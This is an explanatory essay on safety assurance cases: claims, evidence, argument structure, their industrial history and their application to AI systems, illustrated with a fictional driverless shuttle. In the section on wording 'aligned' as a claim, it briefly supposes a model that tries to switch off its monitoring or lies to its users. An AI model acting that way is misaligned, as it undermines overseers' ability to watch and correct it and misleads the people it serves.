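# Assurance: confirming safety claims with evidence that an independent party can examine

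## What does it mean to assure that a system is safe?

Assurance is the work of showing that a claim about a system is true, using evidence and reasoning that other people can inspect. Engineers do it for nuclear reactors, airliners, oil platforms and medical pumps, and more recently for AI systems. When a manufacturer merely says its product is safe, a customer can only choose whether to believe it, but the customer can check the claim for mistakes if the manufacturer also hands over its test records, its list of what could go wrong and its reasons for thinking the tests cover that list.

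Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed route between its railway station and its hospital, and the company that built the shuttle tells the town council that it is safe. The council can do little with this claim, because the company hasn't said whether "safe" covers cyclists as well as passengers, or icy evenings as well as dry daylight. Now suppose the company claims instead that the shuttle will cause fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres on this route over the coming year, and attaches the driving logs, the braking tests and an explanation of why results from a test track carry over to the street outside the hospital. The council may still conclude that the company is wrong, but it can now point to a specific gap in the evidence. For example, the logs might stop in September, so nobody has seen the shuttle brake on ice.

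### One word, three meanings

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineering association IEEE jointly publish a standard vocabulary for the field. Their *Systems and software engineering* (2025), numbered 15026-1, defines assurance as the grounds that someone has for "justified confidence" that what a claim states "has been or will be" achieved. The word "justified" matters because confidence can be no more than a feeling. Odd Ivar Haugen, a researcher at the Norwegian company DNV, points this out in *Building Confidence* (2025), and adds that the feeling grows when a story is coherent and easy to take in. Nobody should make decisions about other people's safety based on that feeling alone. Haugen also separates confidence from trust. The council may trust the shuttle company after ten years of honest dealing,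 and that trust has some value, but it doesn't show whether the brakes work.

ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that different communities use "assurance" differently, and the word has at least three meanings. It can mean the activity of confirming a claim, as when a firm has an assurance department. In the 15026-1 definition, it means the grounds that this activity produces. It can also mean the resulting confidence, as in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), a standard for bodies that check other organisations' claims, which defines "level of assurance" as the degree of confidence in the claim.

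Switching between these meanings makes a bad inference look like a good one. Someone who says "We did a great deal of assurance, so we have high assurance" infers confidence from effort without considering the grounds. If the shuttle company spent ten months on testing but ran every test on a dry road, it did a lot of work that gives almost no grounds for a claim about winter. It is clearer to use "assurance" only for the grounds and the work of producing them, and "confidence" for how sure someone is.

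The everyday sense is stronger than any of these. Someone who says "I assure you" is offering certainty, and the standard's definition stops well short of that. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, explains why in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). To be certain that a system will do no harm, an engineer would have to think of every circumstance it will meet and everything that could go wrong in it. Those lists may be endless, and time and money are limited. The engineer can only give the most credible reasons available and hope that hindsight bears them out. Haugen makes the same point from philosophy, that a person can reason well, using sound methods, and still reach a false conclusion.

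The weaker sense is still useful. ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that reducing uncertainty about a figure can be worthwhile even when the figure does not change. If the company's best estimate of the shuttle's stopping distance was nine metres after ten trials and is still nine metres after a thousand, the council can plan around that estimate with more confidence.

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement that a defined property of a system stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions. *Evidence* is the data offered to support the claim, such as test results, inspections, simulations or operating records. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence, together with any assumptions, to the claim. Without an argument, a reviewer has to guess what the evidence shows. An *assurance case* is the inspectable record that joins claim, argument and evidence, and ISO/IEC/IEEE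 expect its argument to be sound. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call the record a *safety case*.

### Testing, verification, validation, audit and certification

Each of these words has a narrower meaning than "assurance," though people often use them as synonyms for it. The definitions in the table follow the 2019 standard and its companion vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020).

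| Activity | What it delivers | On the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | A value for some characteristic, obtained by a set procedure | Stopping distance from 30 km/h on wet asphalt |
| Verification | Confirmation, through objective evidence, that a claim about the past is truthful | "It drove 40,000 km last year without an injury collision" |
| Validation | Confirmation, through objective evidence, that a claim about future use is plausible | "It will stay under its collision limit next year" |
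| Audit | A finding on how far something meets requirements fixed in advance | Whether the depot keeps to its schedule of brake checks |
| Certification | An outside party's statement that something meets specified requirements | A certificate that the braking system meets a named standard |

A test produces a number but doesn't establish whether that number is good enough. If the shuttle needs nine metres to stop, it will stop in time for a cyclist it detects at thirty metres, but not for one it detects at eight. Someone has to compare the stopping distance with the detection distance and defend the conclusion, so even interpreting a test result requires an argument.

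Verification and validation come closest to assurance, because both start from a claim. The line that ISO/IEC draw between them in the 2019 standard is one of time, and it matches the "has been or will be" in the definition of assurance. A reviewer can verify last year's mileage and collision record against the logs. Nobody can verify next year. For that, the reviewer has to judge whether the assumptions and methods behind the forecast are reasonable, and a spotless record helps only if next year will resemble the last one. (Engineers also use the same two words in another way: they *verify* that a built system matches its specification and *validate* that the specification matches what people need. Assurance has to cover both, since a shuttle can follow its specification perfectly while the specification forgets about wheelchairs.)

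Certification is probably the activity that outsiders most often mistake for assurance. A certificate can be very good evidence, but only for the written requirements it covers. ISO/IEC also point out, in a note to their 2020 vocabulary, that such a statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

In his talk *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), Robert Stroud of the safety consultancy Adelard asked whether his car was roadworthy and showed two certificates from Britain's yearly vehicle test. The car passed without remarks in April 2025. It passed again in April 2026, with advisory notes about a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp, and the new certificate runs until April 2027. An inspector judged the car fit for the road on the day of the test, but the owner needs more than the certificate to support the separate claim that it will be fit in January with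 that nail in its tyre.

### Where safety cases came from

For most of industrial history, safety rules were written after accidents and prescribed specific remedies. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Legislators then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. Laws and engineering codes likewise required particular tests and valves for steam boilers. The boiler rules worked. Rushby reports that British boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade ending in 1875 to 317 in the decade ending in 1895, and deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though boilers were running at much higher pressures by then. But such rules address only failures that have already happened, and a new kind of machine can fail in new ways.

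The alternative is a rule that sets a goal. Peter Wilkinson, a safety official in the Australian government, compared the two kinds of rule in *Safety Cases* (2002). British regulations of 1965 barred anyone from using a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. If the law does not list the steps, the factory cannot show compliance by ticking them off and has to explain why what it did is enough.

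The nuclear industry adopted safety cases early. British engineers began writing them for reactor designs in the 1950s, after the 1957 accident at Windscale, and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced a licensing system that required one for every plant. According to Rushby, these early cases were narratives that described the design and gave the reasons for it. This form stopped working in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor whose emergency shutdown relied on computers. The engineers had no good way to fit a computer into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument for why the evidence met the safety goals. Even then, reviewers often had trouble finding the argument in the prose, so during the 1990s researchers developed ways of setting it out as a hierarchy of claims.

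Other industries came to the idea through a government review and a series of disasters. In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk be responsible for controlling it, that regulations set goals, and that precautions be in proportion to the risk, taking cost into account. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and in 1976 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin. European law then required operators of hazardous sites to write a safety report, a requirement that applied to British manufacturers from 1984.

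The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, endorsed safety cases, and regulations made in 1992 put the main recommendations into effect, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Each installation then needed an accepted safety case to operate, and *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) dates the end of the changeover to November 1995. Stroud starts the history of safety cases with Piper Alpha, which is fair for their spread across British industry, but the idea is about thirty years older.

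Britain introduced safety case regulations for its railways in 1994. Cullen returned to safety cases when he led the inquiry into the train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, still quotes his view that such regimes should "encourage people to think as actively as they can to reduce risks". After 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, Britain extended what is in effect the same duty to high-risk residential buildings.

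### Showing compliance and making a case

A prescriptive standard usually has an argument behind it too, since the committee that wrote it presumably had reasons to think its tests and reviews would make a system safe. But the committee publishes only the list of tests and reviews, without the reasons. Rushby's main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. A developer may use a newer method if they explain how it meets the safety objectives, but this is hard because the guidelines don't explain how their own methods meet them.

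Compliance with a published standard is not inferior to a tailor-made safety case. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious airliner incident had been traced to software that failed to meet its requirements, although some had come from faulty requirements. He also worried that a tailor-made safety case may be read only by its developers and a regulator, whereas a published standard has had the attention of a whole profession. He proposed a hybrid in which the profession agrees on templates for arguments and each developer adapts one.

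Compliance with a standard is persuasive evidence of safety to the extent that the standard draws on experience with similar systems. Haugen notes that engineers often treat conformity with an international standard as a reason to stop asking questions. For a novel technology such as AI, a standard may exist before there is any settled practice for it to record, so engineers have to keep asking. The shuttle company can cite a braking standard based on decades of experience with road vehicles. A certificate of compliance is much weaker evidence for the software that decides whether a shape at the kerb is a child or a litter bin, so the company has to provide more of the argument for that software's safety itself.

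In practice the two approaches mix. Wilkinson describes how an operator writes down its own controls, the regulator accepts them, and from then on it is an offence to run the site in any other way. The operator has, in effect, written a prescriptive rule for itself. Writing a safety case can be as useful as having the finished document. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1970s platform that had been altered to take a second pipeline. While preparing its safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million fixing the problem. But the draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) notes that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, because people have to carry out what it requires.

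### Who is involved

The developer builds the system and normally supplies most of the evidence. In hazardous industries, whoever runs the installation must make the safety case, and under ONR's principles a nuclear licence holder cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. Wilkinson puts this duty on the operator because a regulator can never be on site all the time and only the operator knows the plant well enough. He also wants the workforce involved, because they know what really happens. On the shuttle route, an attendant might have noticed that delivery vans block the hospital stop every weekday morning, which no test track would have revealed.

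A reviewer examines the claim without having built the system or depending on a favourable answer, though deciding how independent the reviewer must be is harder than it sounds. A regulator can also forbid operation. It has to look beyond the paperwork, because Wilkinson had seen well-run installations submit poor safety cases and badly run ones submit cases that made them look better than they were. Where no regulator is involved, the buyer, here the town council, often decides whether to approve the system.

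The remaining parties are the users and everyone else the system could hurt. Passengers can decline to board, but a cyclist at the hospital crossing hasn't chosen to take the risk. She will almost certainly never read the safety case, so she depends on the reviewer and the regulator having read it properly. The amount of risk she bears is also only partly an engineering matter. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk by what is accepted in a given context under "the current values of society", and the shuttle company's test results cannot show what society accepts.

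## What makes a safety claim true or false?

If the shuttle company says only that "the shuttle is safe", it and the town council can argue for years without either side being wrong. Suppose the shuttle knocks over a cyclist. The council takes this as proof that the claim was false. The company replies that one bruised elbow in two years of service fits what it meant by "safe". Nobody can settle the argument because the two sides didn't agree beforehand on what would count against the claim.

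A note to the definition of "claim" in the 2025 ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary lists seven parts that a claim may contain: the property, which must be "unambiguously defined"; the limits on its value; the limits on the uncertainty about whether the value meets them; the period the claim covers; the uncertainty about that period; the conditions; and the uncertainty about the conditions. A claim can lack some of these and still qualify, but each omission leaves room for people to dispute, after something goes wrong, what the claim meant.

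### Building the shuttle claim

The shuttle and all its figures are fictional. The company starts by replacing "safe" with something people can observe, the number of injury collisions per kilometre driven. It then has to define "injury collision", because the term could be read to include or exclude a passenger breaking a wrist when the shuttle brakes hard without touching anything, or a car running into the back of the shuttle at a red light. Suppose the company and the council agree to count any contact between the shuttle and a person or another vehicle after which someone needs medical treatment, whoever was at fault. The collision at the red light then counts if someone needs treatment. The broken wrist doesn't count because the shuttle touched nothing, so the company needs another claim to cover falls on board.

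A property can also be a behaviour. In an earlier edition of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2013) distinguish limits on the states a system may be in from states it must reach. "The shuttle never moves with its doors open" is a limit on states, and a single video clip could refute it. But a shuttle that spent all year in the depot would satisfy it, so the council would also want a claim that the shuttle gets to the hospital. A collision rate is a consequence of how the shuttle and everyone else on the road behave. It is harder to predict than the position of a door, but closer to what the council cares about.

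The claim also needs a limit, such as "below one injury collision per million kilometres". If the company claimed only that the shuttle has "a low rate of injury collisions", no collision record could contradict it, because "low" doesn't specify a number. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow a claim to limit several values at once, so the company could add a much stricter limit for fatal collisions.

If the claim doesn't state a period, the company can always ask for more time. After a bad month it can point out that the year isn't over, and after a bad year it can predict that the rate will fall over the decade. So the company names 2027. Naming the year also protects the company, since nobody can hold it to the same figure in 2035, when the shuttle is old.

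The conditions are route R, daylight, a speed of 30 km/h or less, and software version 4.2. Without them, nobody could say whether a collision at midnight on a snowy diversion counts. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a condition as a measurable attribute, so "daylight" needs a rule, such as the hours between sunrise and sunset. The software version belongs in the list because, as ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019) noted in the previous edition, claims usually relate to specified versions of a product. If the company installs version 4.3 in June, the claim about 4.2 stops applying, and the company has to show that its old evidence still holds for the new software. The claim now reads:

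> During 2027, on route R, in daylight, at 30 km/h or less, with software version 4.2, injury collisions occur at a rate below one per million kilometres.

Conditions make a claim easier to defend by making it cover less. This claim leaves out every journey home from the hospital after dark, which in December is most journeys home. The speed condition also excludes one of the failures that the council most needs to know about. If the software fails and the shuttle hits a pedestrian at 45 km/h, the collision falls outside the stated conditions, so it doesn't make the claim false.

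In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat an assumption as a condition on the claim it supports, so a claim G that rests on an assumption A becomes "G, given A". An analyst can carry the condition up to the main claim, where readers will see it. To remove it, the analyst has to assess how likely A is to hold, and how likely G is with and without A. The shuttle company can therefore keep "at 30 km/h or less" in its main claim, or remove those words after showing how reliable the speed limiter is and what happens when it fails.

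The period and conditions are also uncertain. An urgent security update might replace version 4.2 in August, and a delayed shuttle might finish its last run after sunset. The company could state that version 4.2 has at least a 90% chance of staying in service until December, and that fewer than one run in 500 will end in the dark. Without such figures, the council can't tell how much of next year's service the claim will cover. A true claim may be a poor basis for a decision if its conditions hold on only half the runs.

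### What one year can show about a rate

"Rate" can mean two things here. Suppose the shuttle will drive 40,000 km under the stated conditions in 2027. If the rate is the number of injury collisions divided by the distance, one collision gives 25 per million kilometres, so the claim is true only if there are none. A dangerous shuttle could have none by luck. If collisions happen independently, a shuttle that averages ten per million kilometres has a 67% chance of a year without one.

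The company should therefore mean the underlying rate, the average the shuttle would have over a very long distance under the same conditions. This reading has the opposite weakness, because the company can blame any collision on bad luck.

To deal with that excuse, the company adds a limit on uncertainty to its claim: the probability of any injury collision in the 40,000 km planned for 2027 is below 4%. At one injury collision per million kilometres, the expected number in 40,000 km is 40,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.04. The chance of at least one collision can't be greater than the expected number, so an underlying rate below one per million implies a chance below 4%.

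If a collision happens anyway, both sides know that it had less than a one-in-25 chance of happening if the claim is true. The council can still believe the claim, but it has good reason to doubt it and doesn't have to negotiate with the company over how surprising the collision is. After two independent collisions, bad luck is hardly a credible explanation, since the chance of both would be less than one in a thousand if the claim were true.

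### Confidence about the claim

The 4% describes the shuttle. How confident the council should be in that figure depends on the evidence. If the company finds records of another 100,000 km of collision-free driving, the council can be more confident in the claim, even though the shuttle and its collision rate haven't changed.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with a weather forecast in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow and, because past records show that one in 20 such forecasts is wrong, adds that they are 95% confident. The 95% describes the forecasting process. It would still apply if the forecast itself contained a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

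The uncertainty that a claim allows is easy to confuse with confidence that the claim is true, and standards committees have drawn the distinction differently. An integrity level is a grade that engineers assign to a function, such as emergency braking, according to how much risk depends on it. In 2013, ISO/IEC defined an integrity level as a kind of claim that includes the allowable uncertainty. Since 2019, the vocabulary has defined it as a degree of confidence that the system meets a claim. When a safety document gives a figure of 95%, it is therefore worth checking whether the figure describes the system or the strength of the case for it.

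Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system will be safe as a function of the probability of safety stated in the claim and the confidence in the argument for it. They don't specify the function, but there is a trade-off between the two. A developer who claims that an AI system poses no cyber risk at all will struggle to justify much confidence in that. It is easier to support a weaker claim, such as that the probability of harm above a given number of dollars or lives is no more than a stated percentage.

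A developer can also take this too far. The council could be almost certain that the shuttle will cause fewer than 500 injury collisions per million kilometres, and it would have learned nothing useful. A confidence figure means little to someone who hasn't read the claim it belongs to. Even with both in hand, ISO/IEC warn that nobody has a straightforward way to convert an amount of uncertainty into a degree of justified confidence, and that the decision maker still has to exercise judgement. (How many kilometres of driving would justify confidence in the shuttle claim is a question about evidence, and the answer is a great many.)

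### "Acceptably safe"

Many safety cases claim that a system is "acceptably safe". This claim combines a fact about the size of the risk with a judgement that people should accept a risk of that size. ISO/IEC/IEEE characterise risk as the severity of the harm combined with its likelihood. Even if the council knew the shuttle's collision rate precisely, it would still have to judge whether the risk was acceptable before letting the shuttle run.

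ISO/IEC/IEEE use the term *approval authority* for whoever gives the approval, which on route R is the council. They note that when one company develops a product and sells it off the shelf, the buyer may have reason to ask how independent the approval authority is. The shuttle company knows far more about the shuttle than the council does, but that expertise doesn't entitle it to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear for the sake of its sales.

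The council can make its judgement checkable by fixing a *risk criterion*, a reference point for deciding how much a risk matters. Suppose it decides, before seeing any test results, to accept a shuttle that causes fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres. Under the 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE companion standard on assurance cases, a developer can record "tolerability targets" for each hazard in the context of a claim, so the company copies the council's figure into its safety case. "Acceptably safe" now means "within the council's limit". A reviewer who thinks the limit is too lax can still check whether the shuttle meets it.

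Setting the limit still takes judgement, but that judgement is now recorded in a dated council resolution with a list of votes, and residents can challenge it without understanding the braking tests. The date matters because if the company first measures a rate of 0.9 and then proposes a limit of one, the limit doesn't test anything. The choice of quantity also matters, because the shuttle could meet an average for the whole route even if every collision happened at the hospital crossing. The council might want one limit for passengers and a stricter one for people outside the shuttle, who never chose to board.

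One bad way to turn a judgement into a fact is to report that someone has made the judgement. A sample claim in the companion standard reads "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel." This is either true or false, and anyone can check it against the minutes of the panel's meetings. But it is a claim about the panel, so it would still be true if the panel had overlooked the icy bend by the station.

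### How people word claims about AI systems

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single top-level claim for every AI system that the US Department of Defense fields. The claim is that the system, when kept within its defined scope, will do its intended job "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The scope sets the conditions under which the claim must hold, and the lifecycle, from design to disposal, sets the period. The claim also covers usefulness, so it is false if the system is harmless but fails at its mission.

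Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no limit for what counts as "unacceptable" in the top-level claim. They assume that no system is free of risk, and they prescribe no acceptable level of risk or performance. Developers have to write more specific claims under the main one and set up a procedure by which stakeholders say whether they accept the risks. No test can therefore contradict the top-level claim until someone fills in the limits. Under the framework, a system also counts as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the claim and have accepted the case for it, so a system can be assured even though the claim is false.

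*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims it found into types. The types overlap, and one safety case may use several. The table paraphrases the paper's sample wordings and adds what each would still need to be testable.

| Type of claim | Sample wording | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | A property, and a limit in place of "acceptably" |
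| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as the previous version on misuse benchmarks and measures of consistency | The previous version's results, and the margin allowed |
| Constrained | The system is safe with text from internal sources, used by authorised employees | The harms that count, and a limit on them |
| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe within tested limits, and stops or hands over to a person when it leaves them | How quickly it must notice, and how often it may fail to |
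| Capability-limited by outside controls | The system cannot connect to the internet or to external databases | The software version, the period, and the attacks it must withstand |
| Capability-limited by the model itself | The system cannot start tasks without explicit human instruction | What counts as a task, and the prompts it must withstand |

The envelope-constrained claim would close the gap in the shuttle's speed condition by requiring the shuttle to detect when it passes 30 km/h and then slow down or stop. The capability-limited claims come closest to being testable as they stand, since a single connection to the internet would refute "cannot connect". But no number of failed attempts to connect will prove that claim, because "cannot" is absolute.

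### Claims relative to an older system

Developers use marginal claims when nobody can measure how safe a system is in absolute terms. Lee and colleagues recommend that the developer name the older system, justify choosing it, and show that the new system's risk exceeds the older one's by no more than a set margin. They found that comparisons with a baseline often lack numerical limits or any statement of whether the baseline itself was ever assured. The baseline's assurance matters because a new system can be at least as safe as an older one and still be dangerous.

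Even when the developer states the margin, safety can decline over successive comparisons. Suppose the shuttle replaces a bus that has 1.2 injury collisions per million kilometres, and the council allows a margin of 0.2, so a shuttle at 1.4 passes. If the council compares each later model only with the one before, the fifth shuttle model could reach 2.2, even though each model passed as "at least as safe" as its predecessor. The council can prevent this drift by comparing every new model with the original bus or with a fixed criterion.

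Lee and colleagues tried out a marginal claim on a system for scoring bids for government contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, and the claim was that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI.

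Lee and colleagues then compare the 2.8% with an acceptance threshold of 5%, although under their own method they should compare the difference between the two processes, which is −0.2 percentage points. The system passes either way, but the tests aren't equally strict. A process with 7% inconsistency would fail the first test but pass the second if the margin on the difference were five points.

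These figures give some support to "reliable", at least for synthetic bids, but very little to "fair", because two reviewers who both mark down small firms can agree perfectly. Lee and colleagues list "fairness deviation" among their measures, but the figures in their main argument are for inconsistency.

### Can "fair" and "aligned" be claims?

"The system is fair" is too ambiguous to meet the definition of a claim. Fairness is hard to put into numbers, but that doesn't rule it out, because ISO/IEC/IEEE expressly allow claims about properties that nobody can measure numerically. For the bid-scoring system, "fair" could mean that a bid gets the same score whatever name is on the cover, or that capable small firms lose out by mistake no more often than capable large ones. A system could meet the first standard perfectly and still fail the second if its scoring rules reward a long list of past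 contracts.

Either meaning can become a proper claim, such as "During 2027, with this model version and these scoring rules, changing the bidder's name alters the score by more than one point in fewer than 1% of bids." Somebody still has to decide that this is the kind of fairness that matters. Like the council's collision limit, that decision is a judgement, and it needs the same openness about who made it.

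"The model is aligned" is harder to make precise. It usually means that a model pursues what its developers or users intend, but that doesn't specify whose intentions count when the two conflict. It is also unclear whether "aligned" describes the model's behaviour or something inside the model that produces the behaviour. A developer can write a testable claim about part of this, such as "In our coding tool, during 2027, this version of the model tries to switch off its monitoring in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks." Because that claim covers only attempts to switch off monitoring, it could be true of a model that often lies to its users.

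ISO/IEC/IEEE allow a claim to combine several others, so a developer could define "aligned" as a list: the model doesn't evade monitoring, doesn't deceive its users, doesn't act beyond its instructions, and so on, each with its own limits and conditions. Each item may be true or false. The definition's weak point is that the developer also has to argue that the list is complete, and a reviewer can challenge that by naming one harmful behaviour it omits.

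## How do evidence and reasoning support a claim?

The council has to decide about the shuttle before 2027, so it can't check the company's claim by counting that year's collisions. The company has to infer the claim from evidence available now, such as how well the shuttle brakes and how often cars have run into buses on the same road. A good argument breaks that inference into steps small enough for a reviewer to question one at a time.

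### From the main claim down to the evidence

The company starts with its main claim, that under the stated conditions the rate of injury collisions will be below one per million kilometres. It then looks for *sub-claims*, narrower claims that together would establish the main one. Suppose it chooses two: injury collisions in which the shuttle drives into someone will stay below 0.5 per million kilometres, and those in which someone runs into the shuttle will stay below 0.3. The *reasoning step* from these to the main claim is to add the two limits, which gives 0.8, below the claimed limit of one.

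The addition works only if every injury collision is of one kind or the other, so the company has to claim that too. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call such a statement a *side-claim* because it justifies how the author split the claim above it. Assurance 2.0 is the strict method they propose for writing assurance cases. The company can support its side-claim with a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for what could go wrong.

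The company keeps splitting claims until it reaches ones that evidence can support directly. It may also accept some claims without support, for instance that traffic in 2027 will be much like traffic in the years its records cover. Such a claim is called an *assumption*, and once the company has written it down, the council can object to it.

```
Main claim: fewer than 1 injury collision per million km
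|
+-- Step: add up the rates for each kind of collision
    |
    +-- Sub-claim: shuttle drives into someone, below 0.5
    |     +-- Evidence: detection and braking trials
    |
    +-- Sub-claim: someone runs into shuttle, below 0.3
    |     +-- Evidence: ten years of bus collision records
    |     +-- Assumption: 2027 traffic resembles those years
    |
    +-- Side-claim: there is no other kind of injury collision
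          +-- Evidence: hazard analysis
```

The lowest steps, from evidence to claim, are easy to get wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing two claims for each body of evidence, one about what the engineers measured and one about what the measurements mean. The trial log might show that the shuttle stopped in time at all 200 staged crossings. To conclude that the rate is below 0.5 per million kilometres, the company also has to know how often people step into the road on route R and whether its dummies move like people.

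Their example of what happens without this separation comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the figures left out the planes that had been shot down, so they showed where a plane could take damage and keep flying. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the engine, where the returning planes had fewer holes.

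### Two ways to draw the tree

Engineers usually draw such a tree in one of two notations. Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and Tim Kelly of the University of York invented the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Either notation can show the shuttle's argument.

| Part of the shuttle's tree | In CAE | In GSN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim and sub-claims | Claims, in ovals | Goals, in rectangles |
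| Adding up the rates | Argument, in a rounded box | Strategy, in a parallelogram |
| Trials, bus records, hazard analysis | Evidence, in rectangles | Solutions, in circles |
| "There is no other kind of injury collision" | Side-claim, in an oval beside the step | Another goal, or an assumption if nothing supports it |
| "2027 traffic resembles those years" | Claim marked as an assumption | Assumption, in an oval marked A |
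| Route R, daylight, 30 km/h, version 4.2 | Part of the main claim's wording | Context, in a box with rounded ends |

The word "argument" can confuse readers because it means a single step in CAE, whereas *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) reserves it for the whole tree.

An argument can be neatly diagrammed and still be bad. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues point out that every line in the diagram is an assertion someone could dispute. On the shuttle's tree, the company asserts that the sub-claims are enough to support the main claim, that the hazard list suits this vehicle and this road, and that the trials are good enough evidence for the claim above them. Hawkins and colleagues want a separate *confidence argument* for each assertion, explaining why a sceptic should accept it and what gaps in knowledge remain. They keep these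 apart from the safety argument because mixing the two tends to produce long, rambling documents in which weak points are hard to find.

### Valid, sound and convincing arguments

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. "Every blue vehicle stops in time, the shuttle is blue, so the shuttle stops in time" is valid, but its first premise is false, so it doesn't show that the shuttle stops in time. A *sound* argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is true.

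The shuttle's argument is valid because the main claim follows arithmetically from the two rates and the side-claim. Suppose a hospital porter points out that the shuttle's doors open across a cycle lane. If an opening door injures a cyclist, that counts as an injury collision under the agreed definition, even though the shuttle didn't drive into her and she didn't run into it. The side-claim is therefore false, and the argument is unsound.

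The main claim may still be true, since door collisions might be very rare. The argument no longer supports it, but it would be a logical error to conclude that the shuttle must exceed its limit. The company can repair the argument by adding a third sub-claim, that door collisions stay below 0.1 per million kilometres, and finding evidence for it. The total is then 0.9, which is still below one.

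ISO/IEC/IEEE now requires more of an assurance case than it used to. The 2019 edition of its standard defined an assurance case as an artefact that "supports the contention" that its top-level claim is satisfied. The 2025 edition requires "a convincing and sound argument", and its notes explain that an argument with some false premises isn't sound.

Read literally, the new definition has the odd consequence that a company can't have an assurance case for a claim that later turns out to be false, because a sound argument never has a false conclusion. The old wording allowed this. Under the new definition, the company, the council and the reviewer might all have wrongly believed they had an assurance case before the porter spoke up. The 2025 vocabulary still defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence, and people can have justified confidence in something false, so a company could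 have assurance in the standard's sense without having an assurance case.

Nobody can apply this definition as an acceptance test, because it would require knowing that every premise is true. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also require soundness, say that fallible people can't know this. An engineer can instead give reasons for believing each premise and record who examined them. It also helps to choose premises that are no stronger than the main claim needs. If the company's best estimate is that the shuttle drives into someone 0.2 times per million kilometres, "below 0.5" is much more likely to be true than "exactly 0.2", and it is enough to support the main claim. Everyone still aims for soundness, but the council bases its decision on how good the reasons are.

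Being "convincing" is a separate requirement that depends on the audience. A reviewer may reject a sound argument because she can't follow it. The two-part argument would probably have convinced most people who never watched the doors open.

### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is *deductive* if the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them, and *inductive* if they only make it likely. "We found twelve hazards and controlled all twelve, so the shuttle is safe" is inductive, because there may be a thirteenth. It becomes deductive if the company adds the side-claim that there are no other hazards.

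Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". When sub-claims merely suggest a conclusion, they argue, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing, and the missing piece may be the source of danger. An engineer who has to write "there are no others" will probably look for others. If nobody yet knows how to close a gap during early design, they suggest inserting an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

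This strictness also catches mistakes that look harmless. Suppose the shuttle detects obstacles with a camera and a radar, and either is enough to stop it in time. An engineer might write "the camera works or the radar works" and then support only the part about the camera, which leaves the argument without support when the camera fails. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), a valid argument for such a design has to cover three situations: both parts working, only the camera working, and only the radar working. It has to cover the first because two working parts can interfere with each other, for instance if the shuttle hesitates when the camera and radar disagree.

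Defenders of inductive steps argue that engineers can rarely be certain about the world. Hawkins and colleagues report that inductive arguments typically dominate safety cases, and that assertions can be demonstrated with certainty in very few situations. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, give the usual form of a step as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the letters after "unless" are exceptions. They stress the three dots because the list of exceptions is never complete. On this view, a deductive step with a "no others" side-claim only hides that incompleteness.

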